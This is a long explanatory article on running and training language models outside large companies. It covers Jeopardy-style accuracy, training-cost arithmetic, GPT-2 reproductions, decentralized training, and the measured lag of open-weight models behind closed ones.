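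Two ways to estimate a model's confidence are to use the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer and to ask it how sure it is. *GRACE* (2025) tried both with several models and compared the results with human quiz teams. On most questions, a team that knew the answer was more than 50 percent likely to buzz in, while the models stayed below 45 percent. GPT-4 was the most likely to buzz in with a wrong answer. Newer models may do better.

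A hobbyist could also train a confidence formula on old clues, as IBM did. At 32 clues a second, Qwen2.5 14B would take 13 minutes to answer about 25,000 clues, as many as Watson trained on.

Qwen2.5 14B took a median of 0.83 seconds per clue while handling 32 at once, so it would have met the show's three-second limit. But many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model, running in a data center at its highest reasoning setting, takes 119 seconds to begin its answer. At the reported 64 tokens per second, that is more than 7,000 tokens of reasoning, which would take about five minutes on Willison's hardware.

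If users switch off the reasoning, the model starts to answer almost at once. Its score on Artificial Analysis' general index drops from 20 to 10, but the index consists mainly of long professional and scientific tasks, so the loss on quiz clues may be much smaller.

Once the model is on the computer, it needs no internet connection, so it can play offline, as Watson did. It has no information about events after its training unless its owner trains it further or supplies documents as input. IBM could have updated Watson by adding new documents to its collection.

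A home computer now beats Watson on accuracy and meets its time limit without an internet connection, but nobody has shown that it is as good at withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. Its accuracy also varies by type of clue. Qwen2.5 14B got 88 percent of science clues right but only 58 percent of wordplay clues and 48 percent of Final Jeopardy clues, which come at the end of each game.

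Other quizzes are harder still. *Do Open Large Language Models Know What, Where, and When?* tested 14 open models on 2,600 questions from a Russian game that relies on hidden hints and associations. The best model, which has 235 billion parameters and is too big for a gaming card, got 32.4 percent right, while human teams averaged 45.8 percent.

### Why small models miss rare facts

Small models do worst on facts that few people write about. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of short factual questions. On TriviaQA, which comes from quiz websites, they got between 52 and 75 percent right. On SimpleQA, which OpenAI built from questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, none got more than 6 percent. A score on *Jeopardy!* or TriviaQA is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do with obscure questions.

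Language models have improved much faster at reasoning than at recalling facts. Ettinger and colleagues compared models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and works.

| Model | AIME 2024 | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 15.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.8% | 30.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4.6% | 37.2% |
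| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80.6% | 30.9% |

The two newer models are the same size as the older ones but many times better at mathematics. On rare facts, one model's score rose by less than three points and the other's fell by six.

An experiment by Willison helps explain the difference. He asked a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B to add two numbers and write the sum in words. With reasoning switched off, it got 24 percent of 5,070 sums right. With reasoning on, it got 167 of 169 right, because it could write the numbers under each other, add them digit by digit and check the result. Reasoning lets a model work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't supply a minor poet's birthplace if the model's parameters don't contain it.

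Allen-Zhu and Li also used their invented biographies to estimate how much a model can store, and found a limit of about two bits of information per parameter. A date of birth within a 200-year period is one of about 73,000 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits, or eight parameters. At that rate, a model with 27 billion parameters could hold more than 3 billion dates if it did nothing else.

Space is therefore probably not the main problem. The models reached two bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and with 100 appearances they stored about half as much. Famous events appear in training text far more often than that, but obscure ones may appear only a few times.

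Larger models remember more from the same text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that in one series of models, the *Jeopardy!* score rose from 37 percent at 200 million parameters to 62 percent at 3 billion. These models only had to choose between given answers, so their scores aren't comparable with Watson's.

For recalling facts, a model's total number of parameters seems to matter more than the number it uses per token. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes two mixture-of-experts models that use about 3 billion parameters per token but have 30 and 48 billion in total. Both scored 77 on open-ended *Jeopardy!* clues. None of the ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison scored above 75.1, although they all use more than twice as many parameters per token.

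Training choices also affect accuracy. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on everyday knowledge in several languages. In one set of results, Gemma 3 27B got about 60 percent right and the newer Qwen 3.5 27B about 35 percent. Noever and McKee attribute Phi-3's low score to a training mix that favored reasoning and code over trivia.

Language models store some facts in their parameters that they don't give when a user asks for them. *Beyond Math and Code* gave six models a short extra round of training that rewarded answers supported by a collection of texts. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rose from 69 to 81 percent. So little training seems unlikely to have taught it thousands of new facts, so it probably got better at using what it already had. On SimpleQA, it rose only from 2 to 6 percent.

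A general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what a small model knows. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) noted that the model came within a point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on the version of the index in use in August. But Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. Osman says that Qwen3.6-27B beats an older Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, but the written version of his talk adds that the larger model still wins several knowledge and reasoning comparisons in Qwen's own published results.

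### Adding a local search index

A home user can make up for facts the model lacks by giving it documents to read, much as DrQA did. A program splits the documents into short passages and builds a search index of them. When the user asks a question, the program finds the best-matching passages and puts them before the question, and the model bases its answer on them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The text of Wikipedia fits easily on a home drive, so none of this needs an internet connection.

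Smaller models benefit more from being given a passage that contains the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested three sizes of nanochat, a family of small models with public training data, with and without such a passage. On questions that people had asked Google, the passage multiplied the smallest model's accuracy by 2.4 and the largest model's by 1.9. On questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs, the factors were 4.4 and 2.6.

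These gains depend on the search finding the right passage, which it often doesn't. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) reports a more realistic test, in which five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ran on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. The models answered questions about an industrial research report and a public-sector report.

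| Document | Needed evidence that the search found | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial report | 57% | 49 to 75% |
| Public-sector report | 91% | 51 to 82% |

None of the more elaborate search methods the researchers tried, including some based on neural networks, was significantly better than comparing short strings of letters. Even on the public-sector report, where the search found nearly everything, the weakest model got only about half the answers right. The choice of model changed the score on that report by about 30 points, so a user with a good index still needs a model that can extract the right answers from the retrieved text.

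## Training a large language model without a large company

Google trained Gemma 2 27B, which home users can run on a gaming card with better accuracy than Watson's. A community that wanted to make such a model itself would have to train it, which takes far more computation than using it to answer questions.

### Six operations per parameter per token

A simple rule gives the approximate size of the job:

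training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the program multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the network and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. Answering a question requires only this forward pass. In training, the program then works backward from the error in its prediction. For each parameter, it uses two FLOP to calculate how a small change in that parameter would alter the error, and two more to calculate how a change in the layer's input would alter it, because the previous layer needs that result. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online textbook chapter, derives the rule this way. For mixture-of-experts models, the rule counts only the parameters that each token uses.

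OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Training GPT-3 on a hobbyist's single graphics card would take 3.15 billion seconds, or 100 years, if the card sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is about half NVIDIA's rating for the RTX 5090 with the 16-bit numbers normally used in training. *Compute FLOPs*, a web guide to such estimates, gives 30 to 70 percent of the rated speed as typical for a data-center card.

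An RTX 5090 does not have enough memory to train GPT-3. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores each parameter along with its gradient and the running averages used to update it. For GPT-3 this comes to 2.8 TB, nearly 90 times the card's memory.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was much smaller. OpenAI trained the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 GB of text, or about 10.7 billion tokens, but didn't say how many passes it made through the text. Epoch AI assumed 20 passes and estimated that training took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, as quoted in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026). Gundlach thinks 10 passes is more likely, which would halve the estimate.

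At the other extreme, Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though companies rarely publish such figures. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the best models of 2026 probably took more.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Time on one card at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
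|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1 to 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4 to 7 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100 years |
| Gemma 2 27B, 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 670 years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 years |

### Remaking GPT-2

GPT-2 is the only one of these models that can be trained on a single graphics card. It is also the cleanest test of whether hobbyists can rebuild a company's system once computing gets cheap enough, because OpenAI published the design, the target score is fixed, and people have been reproducing the model ever since.

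OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. At the rental price then, $8 an hour per device, this would have cost about $43,000. OpenAI at first held back the largest version, saying that people might misuse it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, released their own replica in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the original. They had to collect similar text themselves because OpenAI kept its training data private. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it free.

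The best-known later reproductions of GPT-2 are by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how he trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in May 2024. Within weeks he trained the full-size model in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In October 2025 he published nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot from scratch. Willison's *nanochat* reports Karpathy's estimate that a 12-hour run would slightly outperform GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy had cut the time to about three hours, as described in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026).

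| Date | Model | Rented hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, by OpenAI | 32 TPU v3 devices | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| May 2024 | smallest GPT-2 | 8 NVIDIA A100 cards | 1.5 hours | $20 |
| Mid-2024 | full-size GPT-2 | 8 NVIDIA H100 cards | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 cards | 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 cards | 3 hours | $73 |

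The 2024 models are close to rebuilds of GPT-2, with the same size and nearly the same design, but they were trained on newer text. The nanochat model's design differs from GPT-2's in about a dozen ways, but Karpathy counts it as a match because it scores slightly higher than GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests.

Changing only the training text cut the record training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours in March 2026. Apidog, a software company, reports a later record of 1.65 hours, with improvements found by an AI agent. At $24 an hour for the machine, that run costs about $40.

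The H100 is a data-center card with 80 GB of memory, not consumer hardware. A machine with eight of them costs a few hundred thousand dollars, but renting one for an evening has become affordable.

### How much of the saving came from hardware

The cost of training a GPT-2 model fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years. Gundlach attributes the first part of this decline, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024, to cheaper hardware (a factor of 10), using fewer FLOP (a factor of 3), and using the hardware more fully (the remaining factor of about 2.25).

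The hardware factor is probably about twice too high. Gundlach compares 420 trillion FLOP per second for the TPU device with 1,979 trillion for the H100, but NVIDIA's figure applies only to networks in which half the parameters are zero, in a particular pattern. Ordinary training runs don't use this feature, and without it the card is rated at 989 trillion. On that basis, hardware became about 5.5 times cheaper, and fuller use of the hardware contributed a factor of about 4.5. Gundlach warns that the inputs could easily be off by a factor of four, so neither estimate is precise.

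The same method works for the whole period up to January 2026. Mintlify, which hosts a guide to nanochat, puts the compute for a run that reaches GPT-2's level at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At full speed, the eight H100s could have done 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three hours, so they ran at about 46 percent of their rated speed. OpenAI's 32 devices could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week and ran at 12 to 24 percent of their rated speed, depending on how many passes OpenAI made through the text.

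| What changed | Factor by which it cut the cost |
|---|---|
| Price of an hour's computing at full speed | about 6 |
| Share of that speed in use | 2 to 4 |
| FLOP needed to reach GPT-2's score | 24 to 48 |

The last two factors are 2 and 48 if OpenAI made 20 passes, or 4 and 24 if it made 10. Either way, better methods cut the cost by a factor of more than 90. With cheaper hardware alone, training GPT-2 would still cost nearly $7,000.

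The pattern resembles chess, where better software produced much of the improvement people had expected from better chips. But part of the saving comes from OpenAI having trained GPT-2 wastefully. Gundlach suspects the company could have trained the model much more cheaply in 2019 by using more text and repeating it fewer times.

Another part may come from the choice of tests. Karpathy trained his models on FineWeb-Edu, a free collection of web pages filtered for educational content. Gundlach points out that such text may be closer to what tests like HellaSwag cover, without being better in general. In that case, a model that matches GPT-2's score could still be worse than GPT-2 at other kinds of writing.

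### A contest for faster training

Many of nanochat's methods come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100 GPUs until its errors in predicting unseen web text fall to a set level, and the fastest run holds the record. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

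The hardware stayed the same, so the whole 31-fold gain came from methods. At $24 an hour, the record run cost 57 cents. A gaming card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take roughly an hour to do the same work if the software suited it, so someone with a good gaming PC can now train a model like the smallest GPT-2.

METR also used an AI model to help sort the records by where their ideas came from. Contestants gained a factor of 6.7 from techniques they took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from techniques they adapted, and 1.6 from their own ideas, which became more common as the contest went on. The most influential of these is Muon, an *optimizer*, the part of a training program that sets how far to change each parameter. Moonshot AI and Z.ai later used it to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A public project on a small budget can therefore do original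 research that well-funded labs use.

Further speedups take a lot of work, though. In a second study that year, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent of speed takes about 16 hours of labour, a figure it calls highly uncertain. If the estimate is right, halving the record time would take 69 such steps, or about 1,100 hours, which is more than half a year of full-time work. Watson's developers had reached a similar stage by 2010.

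AI agents can do some of this work. METR had six of them try to improve the March 2026 record without human help. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found only apparent improvements that disappeared when METR measured again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, and up to a budget of very roughly $3,000 they were at least as cost-effective as people. Above that, people were more cost-effective. Most of the agents' cost was for renting H100s to run experiments, and a volunteer would have to pay for that too.

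It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Gundlach found that the methods helped nearly as much in the contest's second track, which uses a model with 350 million parameters. Tests at 1.5 billion parameters looked similar. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with 100 billion, which has to be spread over thousands of cards. Karpathy also found that settings tuned on small models did not always suit larger ones.

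### On one card at home

A developer known as Bl4ckd09 tried the nanochat program on hardware a hobbyist might own, a Windows PC with a 12 GB RTX 4070. According to *nanochat-d24-base-champion* (2026), the card trained a model with 910 million parameters for about 465 hours, or 19 days. The model scored 0.151 on CORE, 59 percent of GPT-2's score. At its rated 200 watts, the card would have used 93 kilowatt-hours, which costs an American household less than $20.

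The shortfall may have little to do with the amount of computation. If the card ran at a little under half its rated speed, it did about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as Karpathy's three-hour run. After another 133 hours of training, the model was better at predicting the text it had trained on but worse at predicting other text, and its CORE score fell to 0.144. It was probably starting to memorize its training text. The card's small memory also limits the size of the model and how much text the card can process before each change to the parameters.

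Bl4ckd09 published the failures along with the result, including 14 unsuccessful attempts to turn the model into a good chatbot. The chatbot versions scored about 27 percent on a multiple-choice exam where random guessing would score 25 percent. On this evidence, a home PC can train a language model from scratch, but the model does not quite match those from 2019.

### Volunteers, governments and foundations

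Training larger models requires money or a donor. At the speed and price of Karpathy's run, renting GPT-3's training compute would cost about $570,000, even without the newer methods. Renting Grok 4's would cost about $900 million. Both estimates cover only one successful run.

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to rebuild GPT-3, whose parameters OpenAI had not released. Their first big contribution was the Pile, 825 GB of text from 22 sources, which they had assembled and released for free by the end of the year. They depended on companies for computers. Google lent them the TPUs for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent them 96 A100 cards for GPT-NeoX-20B.

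The larger of the two models used about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and scored fairly close to GPT-3 on some tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, it got 72 percent right and GPT-3 got 76. EleutherAI never trained a model of GPT-3's size. It became a non-profit institute in 2023, with companies among its backers.

BLOOM, released in July 2022, did reach GPT-3's size. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, the project that made it, which involved more than 1,000 researchers. The French government granted the project computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Training took 384 A100 cards nearly four months and used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Each card averaged almost exactly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed assumed above for a card at home.

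Training BLOOM took more compute than training GPT-3, but BLOOM generally did worse on tests in English. This is partly because the researchers wanted a model for many languages, so they divided its training among 46 of them, along with 13 programming languages.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the OLMo models. They are fully open, so an outsider with enough computing power has everything needed to rebuild them from scratch.

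| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Main source of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20.6 billion | 472 billion | 5.8 × 10²² | CoreWeave |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | French government |
| OLMo 7B | February 2024 | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | Ai2 and partners |
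| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Ai2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Ai2 |

Ai2 reported that OLMo 2 32B was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on a range of standard tests. Olmo 3.1, a later model made by training Olmo 3 further, did better still. It nearly equalled Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on the AIME mathematics competition, although the Qwen model was trained on about six times as many tokens. In 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid to test a different network design.

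Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per card-hour. A university consortium or a rich donor could afford that. But Ai2, the model's developer, also pays a large research staff and runs many experiments before each release. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised it $152 million over five years for open models, about half from each. With that budget, Ai2 is closer to a small, well-funded lab than to a community project.

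Volunteers and non-profits have trained models beyond GPT-3's scale, but always on data-center hardware that a company, a government or a foundation paid for. The students and hobbyists who tried to rebuild Watson could afford the computers but lacked labour and code, whereas EleutherAI had skilled volunteers, free code and a good collection of text, and its main shortage was computers.

### Training over the internet

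Many volunteers might pool their computing power if none has enough alone, as Leela's volunteers did. But training a language model is harder to divide among them than playing practice games, because each change to the model's parameters builds on the previous ones.

In the usual method, every machine holds a copy of the model and uses its own batch of text to work out how each parameter should change. The machines then average their changes and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. Inside a data center, this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

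Home internet connections are far too slow to train a large model by repeatedly exchanging full sets of parameter changes between computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. At 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending and receiving one set of changes would take 8 days. The full training run would need about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

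Researchers have found several ways to cut the traffic, and a project can combine them.

1. **Exchange less often.** In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy for up to 500 steps. Only then do the machines compare how far their parameters have moved, average the movements and start again from the result. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality.
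2. **Send smaller numbers.** A machine can round each change from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, just as quantization shrinks a finished model.
3. **Send only the largest changes.** The machine saves the remainder and adds it to a later exchange, so that small changes in the same direction eventually get through.
4. **Keep working during the exchange.** The machines send one part of the model at a time while they continue to train.

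In 2024 Nous Research, an American startup, used its own method of reducing traffic between machines to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens. The training used 857 times less bandwidth than the ordinary method. Clark reported in *Import AI 384* that the model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way, and wrote that the technique could be a big deal or nothing much.

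Prime Intellect, another startup, then trained a much larger model, INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the rule of six, this took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about the same as GPT-NeoX-20B. The machines trained separately for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes rounded to 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a small Qwen model that Alibaba trained with similar compute around the same time, so training over the internet doesn't seem to have reduced its quality much.

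According to *I can do it with a distributed heart*, an article on the project, the run used 30 clusters of eight data-center GPUs each, with at most 14 online at once. Home computers could not have taken part because they have too little memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, each copy of the model needs 160 GB during training, five times what an RTX 5090 has. The clusters' connections were also faster than a typical home's. At 60 megabits per second, each exchange would have taken about 44 minutes instead of 7.

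One way around the memory limit is to split the model so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. The startup Pluralis Research used this method to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers' machines. Consumer graphics cards can join because no machine needs room for the whole model. The machines have to communicate constantly, however, and Pluralis made this practical by compressing the results by a factor of up to 100.

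Volunteers can help more easily with *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and a program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which machines can do separately, much as volunteers' computers played practice games for Leela. Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2 in 2025. But the company started from an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, so the most expensive part of the training was already done. It went back to a single data center for INTELLECT-3 later that year.

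At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted Nous Research's Consilience 40B, INTELLECT-1 and an 8-billion-parameter model by Pluralis as the largest attempts, finished or not, to train a model from scratch over the internet. They used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about one eight-thousandth to one eight-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. A larger attempt, to train a 72-billion-parameter model, was under way on Templar, a network run by the company Covenant AI.

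Templar was then managing about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that rate, it could have supplied GPT-3's training compute in four days, but Grok 4's would have taken nearly 18 years. Training one copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes more than a terabyte of memory, so this also requires servers.

Epoch AI thinks the technical problems of larger runs are solvable but doubts that such networks can gather enough machines. It estimates what volunteers might supply by looking at Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers to simulate proteins. Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation but only a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4.

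Even this estimate overstates what home computers could do, because in training they have to wait for one another, while in Folding@home each one finishes a small task alone. The methods that save bandwidth also become less efficient as more machines join. Going from one machine to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a data center to get the same result.

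### The price of a leading fully open model

In July 2025, Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Ai2, proposed in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* that an American group make a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek V3 within two years. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for compute.

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times Olmo 3's training compute and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million. Lambert's estimate of the budget needed to reach such a run is 18 to 90 times that. The gap gives some idea of how much a group has to spend on experiments, failed attempts and related models before a run like this one succeeds.

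Lambert aimed for fully open models in 2027 to match the best publicly available models of 2025, and he thought even that unlikely without many more backers. He also doubted that the usual open-source approach, where many people each contribute a small piece, suits building models. He saw a model as a single object that takes expensive resources and intense focus to build, and thought the open-source approach works much better for programs that combine existing models.

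The speedrun partly contradicts Lambert, because its contributors did improve a training method piece by piece, each building on the last record. But they could test an idea in minutes for a few dollars. At the scale he had in mind, each full run costs millions of dollars, so a volunteer can't test a small change.

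## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Volunteers can't afford to train a leading model, so home users depend on the open-weight models that companies release. Most of the best ones are now Chinese. The lag is how long home users wait for an open model as good as a given closed one. By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are 3 to 8 months behind the best publicly available closed models. Those open models are far too big for a gaming graphics card. In a study from August 2025, models that fit on one trailed by 6 to 12 months.

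### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure the lag as the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score on a test and the release of the first open model to reach that score.

The tables that Epoch AI published with the August 2025 study include, for example, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Opus, released on February 29, 2024, was the first in the tables to get 47 percent of them right. Qwen2.5 32B was the first small open model to do as well, on September 17, 2024, a lag of 201 days, or 6.6 months.

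The lag depends on the test. On LM Arena, people compare answers from different models, and their votes for the better answer determine each model's rating. Claude 3 Opus was rated 1,322. No small open model reached that until QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, got 1,336 on March 6, 2025. By this measure, the lag behind Claude 3 Opus is 12.2 months.

Researchers measure the lag at many scores and average the results. Because every score has some error, they also have to decide when two models are level. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the closed model's advantage is not statistically significant. In its October 2025 study, DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-4 scored 126.

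Whether a tie counts as catching up can change the measured lag by months. GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.00 in Epoch AI's May 2026 index table. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on April 7, 2026, scores 149.94. Each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. If a tie counts, GLM-5.1 had caught up with the best closed models available before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and its lag was under five months. If an open model has to score strictly higher, GLM-5.1 had not yet caught up with GPT-5, and its lag was eight months.

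A lag can also be measured backward or forward in time. The backward measure is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. The forward measure is how long it will take an open model to reach the level of today's best closed model. Users and governments usually want to know the forward measure, but only the backward one can be calculated yet.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), calculates how much earlier closed models reached the scores of open ones on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long an open model would need to reach that score.

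Backward lags are slow to reflect sudden improvements in closed models. If no new open model appears, the lag grows by one day each day, whether the best closed model has improved by two points or twenty. An average of past lags also excludes levels that no open model has reached yet. The current gap in points is therefore useful alongside the lag in months.

### Epoch AI's estimates

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Before Epoch AI used the index to measure lags, it had estimated that open-weight models of any size were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's two later estimates are much lower.

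| Period | Average lag | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 (0 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 (7 to 11) |

Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The lag varies widely around the averages. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there was no lag for a few weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

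Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag as widening slightly between the two studies. This is weak evidence of a real change, because four months is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate and Epoch AI also changed its method. The first study averaged over scores, so it counted each lag when an open model caught up, whereas the second averaged over days, so it also counted the time spent waiting for the next open model.

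For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.60. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score 153 days earlier. By May 28, when Epoch AI's analysis ended, no open model in the table had a higher score, and the lag had grown to 191 days. Averaging over days includes this growth, so it gives a longer lag from the same releases.

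The four-month average also depends on the lenient rule for ties. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

Even this estimate of the lag may be too short, according to Epoch AI, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are not public, and companies with leading closed models don't always release their best ones.

### Public and private tests

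A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on very similar tasks, which may not make it better at other work. This is harder to do with a private benchmark.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared two sets of benchmark results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as good as closed models from two months earlier. On its own benchmarks, CAISI (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5, from about eight months earlier.

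CAISI's method resembles the way examiners compare students who have taken different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times out of ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about four times out of ten.

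The gap varies greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
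| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro does badly on the two benchmarks that are not public, as one would expect if its developer had tuned it to public ones. But it does just as badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. It keeps up mostly on benchmarks that every leading model has nearly mastered, and these can't reveal a gap. So the longer lag is probably due only partly to tuning, and partly to the harder tasks CAISI included.

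CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which should ease some suspicion that a US agency chose tests to make a Chinese model look bad. It also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. CAISI had already judged Chinese models to be behind in two 2025 evaluations, one covering earlier DeepSeek models and the other Kimi K2 Thinking.

### One model, six lags

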